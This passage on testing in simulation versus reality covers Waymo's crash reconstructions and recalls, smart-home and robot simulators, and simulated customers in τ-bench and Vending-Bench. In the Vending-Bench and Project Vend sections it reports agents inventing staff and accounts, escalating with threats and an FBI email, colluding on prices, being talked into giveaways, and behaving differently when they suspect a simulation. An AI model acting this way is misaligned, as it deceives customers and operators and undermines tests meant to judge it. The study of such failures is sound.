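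But every crash in the set is one that a human failed to avoid, so a different human might have done better too. A follow-up study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, compared the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road, with both approaching the danger in the same way. Waymo reported in 2022 that the modelled human avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and the software 75 per cent. Much of the software's advantage over the original drivers therefore came from paying attention.

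Scanlon and colleagues list other limits. Their simulated sensors always performed at their average level. The scenes mostly left out uninvolved traffic, which might have hidden the other vehicle, and the software only narrowly avoided some of the crashes. They also point out that an automated driver may cause kinds of crashes that humans don't, and no set of human crashes can test for those.

### The record on the road

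Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles on real streets through June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82 per cent, and the reduction for crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95 per cent.

Waymo made these calculations itself, but outsiders can repeat them from public crash reports. It raised the human figure to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The human figure also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it leaves out freeways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, looked at about 50 million miles and found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, at 1.28 per million miles compared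 with 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin was an exception, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

The road data also give a rough check on the crash reconstructions. In simulation, the software did well at junctions but could do nothing when another vehicle hit it from behind. On real roads, its cars were in 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have been, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end crashes. The broad pattern was the same, though the software and the cities had changed in the meantime.

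The low crash rate doesn't show that the simulator catches most bad software, because Waymo also tests on roads with trained staff in the car, monitors its fleet and withdraws cars from places where they do badly. Any of these measures could make up for a simulator that misses a lot, and several of the failures below were discovered only on the road.

### School buses, floods and closed lanes

A simulation can miss a failure because nobody simulated the situation or because the simulator represented it wrongly. A developer can often find out which by loading a real incident into the simulator with the software the car was running that day. If the simulated car makes the same mistake, the simulator was accurate enough and the situation was missing from the tests. If it behaves properly, something in the simulator is wrong. Waymo has the recordings to do this, but the public accounts of its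 recalls mostly don't show which kind of failure occurred, so what follows is partly inference.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a stopped school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found this incident by monitoring its fleet, but the regulator opened an investigation in October because of media reports. By December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated all of them by 17 November. Austin's school district complained that the updates were not working, and the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began investigating another incident, from 12 January 2026.

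School buses are common, so someone at Waymo had probably thought of them. The cars slowed or stopped at first, which suggests that they detected the bus but misjudged when to go. A simulator could miss that error if its buses never stopped long enough to show whether the car would keep waiting. It could also miss the error if the scoring counted only collisions, because a car that passes a stopped bus when no child is in the way hits nothing. That would be a fault in the scoring rule, like the one that rewarded Sims's falling towers. Once Waymo had recordings of real violations to replay, the simulator no longer lacked the situation. If the same failure survived the update, either the update fixed the recorded cases but not similar ones, or the tests still failed to capture what mattered.

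The flood recall shows more clearly why simulated tests need variety. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because their software might slow them down but still let them drive into standing water on faster roads, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). Waymo had presented its simulated flood only ten weeks before the incident. It could already generate flooded streets, so it lacked either a test on a fast road or a correct understanding of what the water would do to the car. A quiet cul-de-sac full of floating furniture is also an easier test than a long puddle that looks shallow.

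The freeway failures went on longest. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six Waymos driving past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May another seven drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the report, as quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both.

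A simulator might hide an error of representation, such as a failure to recognise a construction zone, if its cones and signs are cleaner than real ones. Wrong priorities appear only when two things happen together, such as a closed lane and fast traffic alongside it, so testing each on its own would not reveal them. Just 50 features of a road scene can be combined into 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three.

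Waymo began updating its software on 16 June, but its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three cars drove into an active construction zone on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day, a Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder while trying to get round police who were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over closed lanes and once because they did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed the police problem before it filed that recall, but at the end of November its only fix for closed lanes was keeping off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

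By the June update, Waymo had thirteen real cases to copy into its simulator, so the later incidents can't be explained by engineers failing to imagine a closed lane. The new closures may have had different layouts, or the simulator may have made closures too easy to recognise. The update may still have helped, since the published counts don't show how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

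The incidents also came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. We can infer little about one human driver from another's carelessness, but all these cars ran closely related software and made the same kind of mistake at the same kind of place. The identical warheads posed the same problem. The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, which isn't true here, because a defect can stay hidden for millions of miles and then show up in seven cars in a day.

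### Showing that a simulator is credible

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles lets developers submit simulated tests as evidence only if they show that the simulator is credible. The method closely follows United Nations guidelines for assessing automated driving. Developers must show what the simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its code and data are sound, whether the staff are trained to use it, and whether it suits the roads and conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

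The developer keeps a file of evidence on each simulation tool, recording which version produced which result, where the input data came from, and the simulator's assumptions and omissions. Engineers verify the code, estimate the numerical errors, and vary the inputs to find which ones change the result most. They then validate the simulator by running the same scenarios physically. They compare the results using a measure of agreement and an acceptable error, and must state how uncertain the comparison is. The rules require more care where a wrong result could hurt people and where the safety case relies heavily on simulation. The approval authority also tests the vehicle itself.

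These rules would help most with situations a simulator represents wrongly. If a simulated car recognises a lane closure at 150 metres and the real one at 60, a track test will show the difference. The rules would help less with situations nobody has listed, because engineers can compare only the scenarios they have thought of. To catch unlisted situations, the EU regulation relies on manufacturers to report safety problems after approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator mostly acts after a defect has appeared on the road.

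## Household devices and robot arms: how often a simulated pass fails

Researchers can safely let smart lights and robot arms fail in reality and count how many of those failures had passed in simulation. Few do this, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control physical machines. One system it covers wrote robot programs that succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 trials on the real robot. If each real trial matched a simulated one, between 10 and 18 of the 72 simulated successes failed on the real robot. The exact number is unknown because the totals don't show how many of the eight simulated failures also failed in reality.

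### Lights watched by a camera

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) sent the same commands to SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and to smart lights in a real home, then compared the results trial by trial. Each trial had a requirement to be met at a fixed moment, such as a light being off 0.1 seconds after the command.

The researchers used a camera to check whether the real lights were on or off. In each session, they first tested whether the camera could clearly distinguish the two, which it sometimes could not at dusk or in the midday sun. In those cases they recorded no verdict, so that missing evidence could not count as agreement.

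They used two measures. If V_S(x) is the simulator's verdict on a scenario x and V_R(x) is the real one, then

verdict fidelity = P( V_S(x) = V_R(x) )

false clearance risk = P( V_R(x) = fail | V_S(x) = pass ).

Verdict fidelity is the chance that simulation and reality give the same verdict, and false clearance risk is the chance that a scenario fails in reality after passing in simulation. Both can be high at once. Suppose a simulator correctly rejects 90 of 100 scenarios and passes the other 10, but 5 of those 10 fail in reality. Verdict fidelity is then 95 per cent, while false clearance risk is 50 per cent.

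In the main experiment with single lights, SimuHome passed all 240 trials. The camera showed 42 failures, which came when the researchers switched a light off and checked it within a quarter of a second. Every light ended up in the right state, so a slightly later check would have found no failures. The home's software reported the wrong state at the chosen moment in 20 trials. When the researchers checked as soon as the command returned, all 240 trials failed. The false clearance risk for the same 240 trials is therefore 0, 8, 17.5 or 100 per cent, depending on what counts as success and when the researchers check.

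A quarter-second delay hardly matters for a bedroom lamp, but it could matter to an agent that reads a device's state right after a command to decide what to do next. Some delays were much longer. When somebody turned on a television without using the smart-home software, the software still showed the old state more than two and a half minutes later.

### Why 17.5 per cent is not the rate for other homes

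The usual 95 per cent interval for 42 failures in 240 trials is

0.175 ± 1.96 × √(0.175 × 0.825 / 240) = 0.175 ± 0.048,

or about 13 to 22 per cent. This range allows for luck if somebody repeated the same mix of trials in the same home. It doesn't allow for differences between homes, because the study measured this rate in only one.

The overall failure rate depends on the mix of delays the researchers chose. In a pilot, they switched the light off and checked it after 0.1 seconds, and it was still on in all five trials. More trials like those would have raised the rate, and longer delays would have brought it close to zero.

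The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but these trials repeated a few actions on two devices. In a later experiment, six of eight sessions produced the same results in all twelve trials.

Other devices may behave differently too. The team ran 200 trials in an office and a second home, and the reported state was never wrong. The software there mostly waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it. The cameras at those sites could not time anything shorter than a second, so nobody knows whether the lights there had the same brief failures.

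### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict false clearances. They grouped earlier trials by requirement, kind of command and the command's route through the system. For a group with n simulated passes, k of which failed in reality, they estimated the risk as (k + ½)/(n + 1). Nine failures in ten passes give a risk of 86 per cent, and no failures in ten give about 5 per cent instead of zero.

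The researchers fixed this risk profile in advance and tested it on a setup whose physical behaviour they had not measured, in which opening or closing a door switched a lamp. The passes here came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome. In all eleven sessions, the profile predicted better than a baseline that used only the route and the delay. In the last eight sessions, the profile's squared error averaged 0.088, compared with 0.200 for the baseline and 0.317 for trusting every pass.

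Eleven wins out of eleven is weaker evidence than it sounds, because so many of the sessions were identical. A simple table of how long each device had taken to respond scored 0.034 in the last eight sessions and beat the profile in seven of them. The researchers had used curtains to keep the lighting steady that day, which may have favoured the table. In the first three sessions, under natural light, the profile did slightly better than the table, but three sessions are too few to show which is better in those conditions. Measuring the actual device seems to be the best predictor when an engineer can do it under steady conditions.

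Adding a second simulator didn't help. The team replayed 160 of the light trials in S5-HES, which simulates the home in steps of a tenth of a second and so couldn't assess the 40 trials with a check after 0.05 seconds. On the other 120, it gave the same result as SimuHome every time, including 21 in which the camera had recorded a failure. Requiring a pass from both simulators would have lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75 per cent (30 of 160) to 17.5 per cent (21 of 120), but only by leaving 40 trials undecided. If two simulators both leave out the time a light takes to respond, the matching results aren't evidence that the time doesn't matter.

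In the earlier tests, the researchers had fixed the commands in advance. When an AI agent planned them instead, the camera showed failures in 12 of 32 simulated passes, and again every light ended in the right state. Two other agents were harder to assess because they followed the scenario in only 52 to 88 per cent of simulated runs. When an agent acts differently in the simulator and in the home, the two verdicts cannot be compared.

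### Four places where an agent's simulator can differ from deployment

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow an account of these differences from robotics. They measure the sim-to-real gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score in deployment, and trace it to differences in what the agent observes, what actions it can take, what those actions cause, and what it is rewarded for.

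An agent's observations can differ from those in testing, for example when it was tested in English but its users write in Chinese. It may understand the request and choose the right tool, but copy a Chinese word into a field that accepts only English. In a study that Liu and colleagues cite, switching from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, and that of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent.

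Actions differ when the test offers a few distinct tools and the real system offers several with almost the same name. Consequences differ when every tool in the test works immediately, while a real one may time out or return an incomplete reply. Rewards differ when the test counts only correct answers, but the user also has to pay and wait for each call.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the four differences separately. They altered 199 tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure. In one of those failures, two servers offered tools with the same name, which froze OpenAI's software for building agents. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 per cent, failed tool calls by about 30 per cent, and misleading information about the tools' cost or speed by about 40 per cent.

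The researchers disturbed every task in these sets, so the figures show which disturbances reduce accuracy most, but not how much accuracy an agent loses in ordinary use. The models were also small or fairly old, so the strongest current ones may cope better. Domain randomisation, which robotics researchers use against the same problem, helped here too. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on disturbed tasks that included no failed tool calls. When tested with failed calls, it still recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy that a model trained on clean tasks had lost to them.

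The four categories overlap. The tests of rewards changed the tools' names and descriptions, which the agent also observes. A slow smart light fits under actions, where Liu and colleagues put delays in carrying out a command, while the television's outdated status fits under observations. The categories are more useful as a checklist of what to vary in a test than for diagnosing a particular failure.

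### Robot arms in a generated video

Robot arms are harder to simulate than lights because somebody has to model every object the arm might touch. A world model avoids that work by learning from recordings to predict the scene. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested eight versions of a robot policy in a world model. A policy is the program, here a neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

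The team further trained Veo 2, a video generator, on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current images from four cameras and a planned series of arm positions, and generates the images the cameras would show next. The policy plans its next movements from these images, the model generates what follows, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then watched the video and marked it as a success or a failure.

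The team ran 80 combinations of familiar scene and instruction both in the model and on a real two-armed robot. The model ranked the eight policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than they achieved on the robot. The team also used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the scenes, then recreated the edited scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the soft toy would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but across only a handful of conditions.

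An accurate ranking helps in choosing between policies, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. Even when the simulated and real success rates match, some of the simulator's passes can be false. Suppose a robot succeeds only in trials 1 to 7 of ten, while the simulator predicts success only in trials 4 to 10. Both rates are 70 per cent, but the robot fails three of the seven trials the simulator predicted it would pass. *TAPESIM* (2026), a study of robots handling adhesive tape, gives the same warning about overall success rates.

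The DeepMind team also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and an instruction that left the robot room for error. Another AI model kept only scenes in which the robot needed both the image and the instruction to see the danger. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. When the team set up these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

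The props let the team check these predicted failures safely. A simulated pass would be much weaker evidence, because the model simulated contact between objects poorly, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

Other world models make the more dangerous error of overestimating how well a robot will do. The one in *DreamFAR* (2026) usually showed robots getting further with their tasks than they really did. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one on 484 movement sequences that had failed in a conventional physics simulator. The world model gave 79 per cent of them a success score above one half. It had learned mostly from successful demonstrations, and a model trained on only one action in each situation doesn't have to learn what a different action would have caused.

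The researchers then altered successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or letting go too early, ran them to see which failed, and trained the model on the results. The share of failures with a high score fell to 30 per cent, though the average over four training runs was 38 per cent. But the share of successes that the model wrongly marked as failures rose from about 31 to 38 per cent. On another set of tasks, only 2.5 per cent of failures got a high score, but the model also marked 99 per cent of successes as failures.

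*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model that was trained on failures as well as successes. Its predicted success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates, over 540 trials. But this test was easier than DeepMind's, because the researchers gave the model each policy's whole sequence of movements, so no policy had to react to a generated image.

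### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

If a simulator is wrong by a steady amount, engineers can measure the error in a few real trials and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for doing this with any set of predictions and a smaller set of real measurements. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robots.

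The engineers run n trials both in reality and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. If Y is a real result and f a simulated one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimated real success rate is

(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i).

The first term is the average result of the extra simulated trials. The second is the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials, and it corrects the first.

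Suppose the robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 extra simulated trials. In 20 paired trials, each run in both simulation and reality, it succeeds 15 times in simulation and 13 times in reality. The correction is 13/20 − 15/20 = −0.10, so the estimated real success rate is 70 per cent. The real trials alone would have given 65 per cent. The estimate is higher because the robot did worse in simulation on those 20 situations than on the 1,000, which suggests that the 20 were harder than usual.

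How much this helps depends on how often the paired trials disagree. The standard error of the estimate is

√( Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n ).

If the two results differ in only two of the 20 pairs, the combined estimate has a standard error of √(0.16/1000 + 0.09/20), or about 6.8 percentage points. Twenty real trials alone have a standard error of 10.7 points, and matching the combined method would take about 49. If four pairs differ instead, with three false clearances and one false alarm, there are still 15 simulated passes and 13 real ones, and the estimate is still 70 per cent. But its standard error rises to 9.8 points, so the 1,000 simulated trials add very little.

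In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a robot that had to pick up a block shaped like a letter. Three sets of 20 real trials gave success rates of 75, 55 and 75 per cent. Adding 1,000 simulated trials and the correction changed these estimates to 70, 66 and 71 per cent. The success rate in 300 separate real trials was 65 per cent.

Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired trials with toy kitchen objects. For an equally precise result, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 per cent for one policy and more than 20 per cent for another. When they dropped the hardest starting position, the second policy's average score rose to 98 per cent, the simulator could no longer predict which trials would go worse, and the method saved no real trials. The differences between simulation and reality varied about twice as much as the real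 results did, so the correction added more noise than the simulated trials removed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every simulated result by a weight λ. Setting λ to zero ignores the simulator, so with a well-chosen weight the estimate need not be less precise than one from real trials alone.

The paired trials must also be a random sample of the situations the estimate is meant to cover. The robot study could only approximate this, because its extra simulated objects came from online libraries. In one experiment, the real robot's average score was 0.825. The simulator gave 0.820 for copies of the real objects but 0.772 for the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.777, which is nearly 0.05 too low for the objects on the real table. For the same reason, paired trials in one home can't correct a simulator's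 predictions for another.

The method is also poor at finding rare failures. If a robot fails once in 1,000 real trials for a reason the simulator leaves out, 60 paired trials have only about a 6 per cent chance of including such a failure. Usually, then, the correction for it will be zero, and the estimate will leave it out too. A proper confidence interval would still allow for it, since by the rule of three, 60 real trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5 per cent.

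## Simulated customers and a real shop run by an AI

Many AI agents deal with people as well as devices, and people forget details, lose patience and make unexpected requests. Developers often test these agents on a simulated user, a language model playing the customer. They can run thousands of these conversations overnight without wasting anyone's time, but an agent that copes well in them may still fail with real customers.

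### Tools played by a language model

In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to simulate the tools an AI agent works with. If the agent gave a command to transfer money or delete a folder, GPT-4 wrote the reply that a real bank or computer might have sent. The researchers therefore didn't have to program each tool, and a mistaken transfer moved no real money. GPT-4 also read the record of each run afterwards and flagged risky actions.

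The researchers ran 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools. By the automatic count, even the safest agent failed in 23.9 per cent of cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 per cent of the flagged failures could really have happened and that the rest, nearly a third, were false alarms. Their figure doesn't show how many of the cases the agents passed would have failed with real tools.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

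τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent has to follow the rules of an airline or an online shop while it books flights or changes orders for a simulated customer. A program then checks whether the company's database has ended up in the right state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who between them did all 165 tasks three times. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8 per cent with some.

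The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, so the agent didn't have to find out what was missing. In the four-part account of the gap, this is a difference in what the agent observes. The simulated customers were also more polite. GPT-4o used polite words in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people, and 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent for people. Annoyed people complained, while simulated customers more often suggested another approach.

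A more capable model doesn't necessarily play a customer better. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the human customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, scored 74.7 and GPT-5 scored 72.4, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the human participants lowered its score on a set of 50 tasks from 70.9 to 64.6, because its behavior became more like theirs in some ways but less in others.

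The automatic check's results also often differed from the human customers' judgements. Customers judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and fully successful in only 67 per cent of those it had marked as successes. Customers can't see the database, so some may have called a wrong booking a success, and other researchers have found faults in the tasks. The results therefore show that the agent's score depends on who plays the customer, but they don't show how well it would serve human or simulated customers.

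### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older agent running on GPT-4o on 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran all the shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each.

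Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was 50 per cent. With the American participants it was 45.2 per cent, but the two averages were close because large errors partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. On those where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time. Across the six levels of difficulty, the average gap between the two success rates was 15.1 percentage points.

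Part of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulated customer. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). The tasks with no successes therefore probably include some on which the agent was just unlucky, and it would tend to do better on those in a second test. The optimiser's curse arises in the same way, from selecting results that were partly luck.

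This problem doesn't affect the comparison between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, and 39.4 per cent of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate of 50 per cent was almost exactly right for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

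The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the simulated failures and about 25 per cent of the human ones. The human customers had more often misunderstood something or left out part of the task. Some of those mistakes may have happened because the participants were acting out written instructions, since someone who wants their own money back is less likely to forget to ask for it.

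Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare many agents, then checking the results with people on a smaller set of tasks. As with the paired robot trials, a check with one group of speakers can't correct the estimate for another.

### A vending machine in a simulator

τ-bench conversations are short, but a shopkeeper has to keep making sensible decisions for months. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested whether agents could do this by having them run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

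The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies.

The simulation used a formula to calculate sales, and no customer ever spoke to the agent. For each product, GPT-4o supplied a normal price, the daily sales at that price and a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink sells 10 cans a day at $2, and each 1 per cent increase in price reduces sales by 1.5 per cent. At $2.40, which is 20 per cent more, sales fall by 30 per cent to 7 cans. The program then adjusted the result for the day of the week, the weather and the range of products, and added random variation.

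Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Claude made a profit in only three of its runs, and in one it sold nothing.

Most of the failed runs, by Claude and other models, began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning a delivery was due, before the goods had arrived. In one run, instead of waiting a few hours, Claude declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, Claude wrote an email to the FBI reporting a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention" over goods that had in fact arrived.

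### The shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* calls this the logical next step after Vending-Bench. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Employees could message the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to ask for products or report problems. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the supply side was still partly simulated.

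Claudius lost money, whereas the earlier Claude model had more than quadrupled its starting balance in an average simulated run. This comparison is loose, because the models were different and there was only one real run. But the losses had clear causes that the simulation didn't include. Employees talked Claudius into discounts and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. Other employees then wanted metal cubes, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. Somebody pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

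Claudius also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with a made-up Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from the company's staff. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another customer copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to offer MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody received one because a person still had to approve every purchase.

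### Which failures the simulation had shown

Vending-Bench had shown that an agent could misunderstand its situation and act on the mistake for a long time. The blazer episode was similar, although Anthropic couldn't explain what had triggered it. Andon Labs recorded a closer match when its staff were slow to process some refunds. An agent acting as chief executive wrote at length about a "nuclear payment" crisis and created many pointless tasks, much as Haiku had escalated its threats over the delivery.

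The most common mistake in the simulation doesn't appear in Anthropic's account of the shop. Claudius kept track of its stock and ordered more when supplies ran low.

Most of the losses came from conversations with customers. A customer in Vending-Bench could buy less when prices rose, but could not ask for a discount or pretend to be somebody else. Mary Morgan asks where an experiment leaves room for independent action, and the problem here is that the formula left the customers none. Nearly all the deception Andon Labs recorded also came from agents trying to satisfy a customer. When asked who made sure prices were fair, one agent invented a four-person pricing team and named its members.

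A simulated customer like those in τ-bench might have revealed some of these failures, but only if it had been instructed to haggle or cheat. A better formula for demand would not have revealed any of them.

The real customers were not typical either. People at AI companies enjoy tricking AI systems, and Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day at each site. These customers were probably harder to deal with than ordinary shoppers, and the simulated ones were much easier, so neither test shows how much money an agent would lose in a normal shop.

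### Later machines, shops and a café

The second phase of the project used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the agent.

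Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent running on the same model. The manager approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused. Anthropic says the two agents shared many blind spots.

People could still trick the new version. One employee convinced Claudius that a colleague had been elected chief executive. Another proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to agree until somebody told them a 1958 law bans such contracts. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded a machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

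Andon Labs used what it had learned to improve the simulator. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists additions including dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. In a version where several agents competed, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the agents agree on a minimum price, then soon sold below it. *AutoVend* (2026) describes several of the simulated supermarkets and online stores that other researchers have since built.

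The company also moved into larger real businesses, partly because models had begun to factor being in a simulation into their business decisions, according to AI Engineer (2026). On 10 April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired human staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Two weeks after opening, the shop had many candles and no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

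In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). By September, the shop was losing money fast, and a visitor found no customers there.

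Vending-Bench could not have predicted an empty shop, because its formula gives every product a normal level of sales before the agent does anything. But the losses don't show that Luna is a worse shopkeeper than a person. Nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager, and new shops often lose money.

An agent called Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, made a different kind of mistake, without any customer tricking it. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches, to avoid wasting fresh ones. Mona hadn't considered what the kitchen could cook or what belongs in a fresh sandwich, and a simulated vending machine doesn't test either.

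### When real tests would harm bystanders

Andon Labs could use real customers because the worst likely outcome was a financial loss that it had agreed to risk. Other tests would put the risk on people who had not agreed to it. For example, a developer might want to know whether an agent that searches the web will repeat false medical advice. Publishing the advice on a fake page and waiting for the agent to find it would be realistic, but patients might find the page too.

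*SafeSearch* (2025) avoids this by adding unreliable pages to the agent's search results without publishing them. The researchers used language models to generate 300 test cases covering five kinds of risk, including misinformation and prompt injection, in which a page contains hidden instructions for the agent. They found that search agents were highly vulnerable, and that reminding an agent to be careful gave only limited protection.

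An agent that passes all 300 fixed cases could still be fooled later, because attackers adapt. The office workers changed their tactics when an agent stopped giving discounts, and people who write misleading pages for a living can do the same.

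## Sealed virtual worlds for testing general AI

Letting an AI agent run a café can show how it handles stock and staff, but not what it would do if it could seize control of a country, which nobody can safely test in reality. Some researchers have therefore proposed raising agents in a sealed virtual world, where an agent could gain enormous power without hurting anyone outside. These proposals mostly concern general AI, a system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can.

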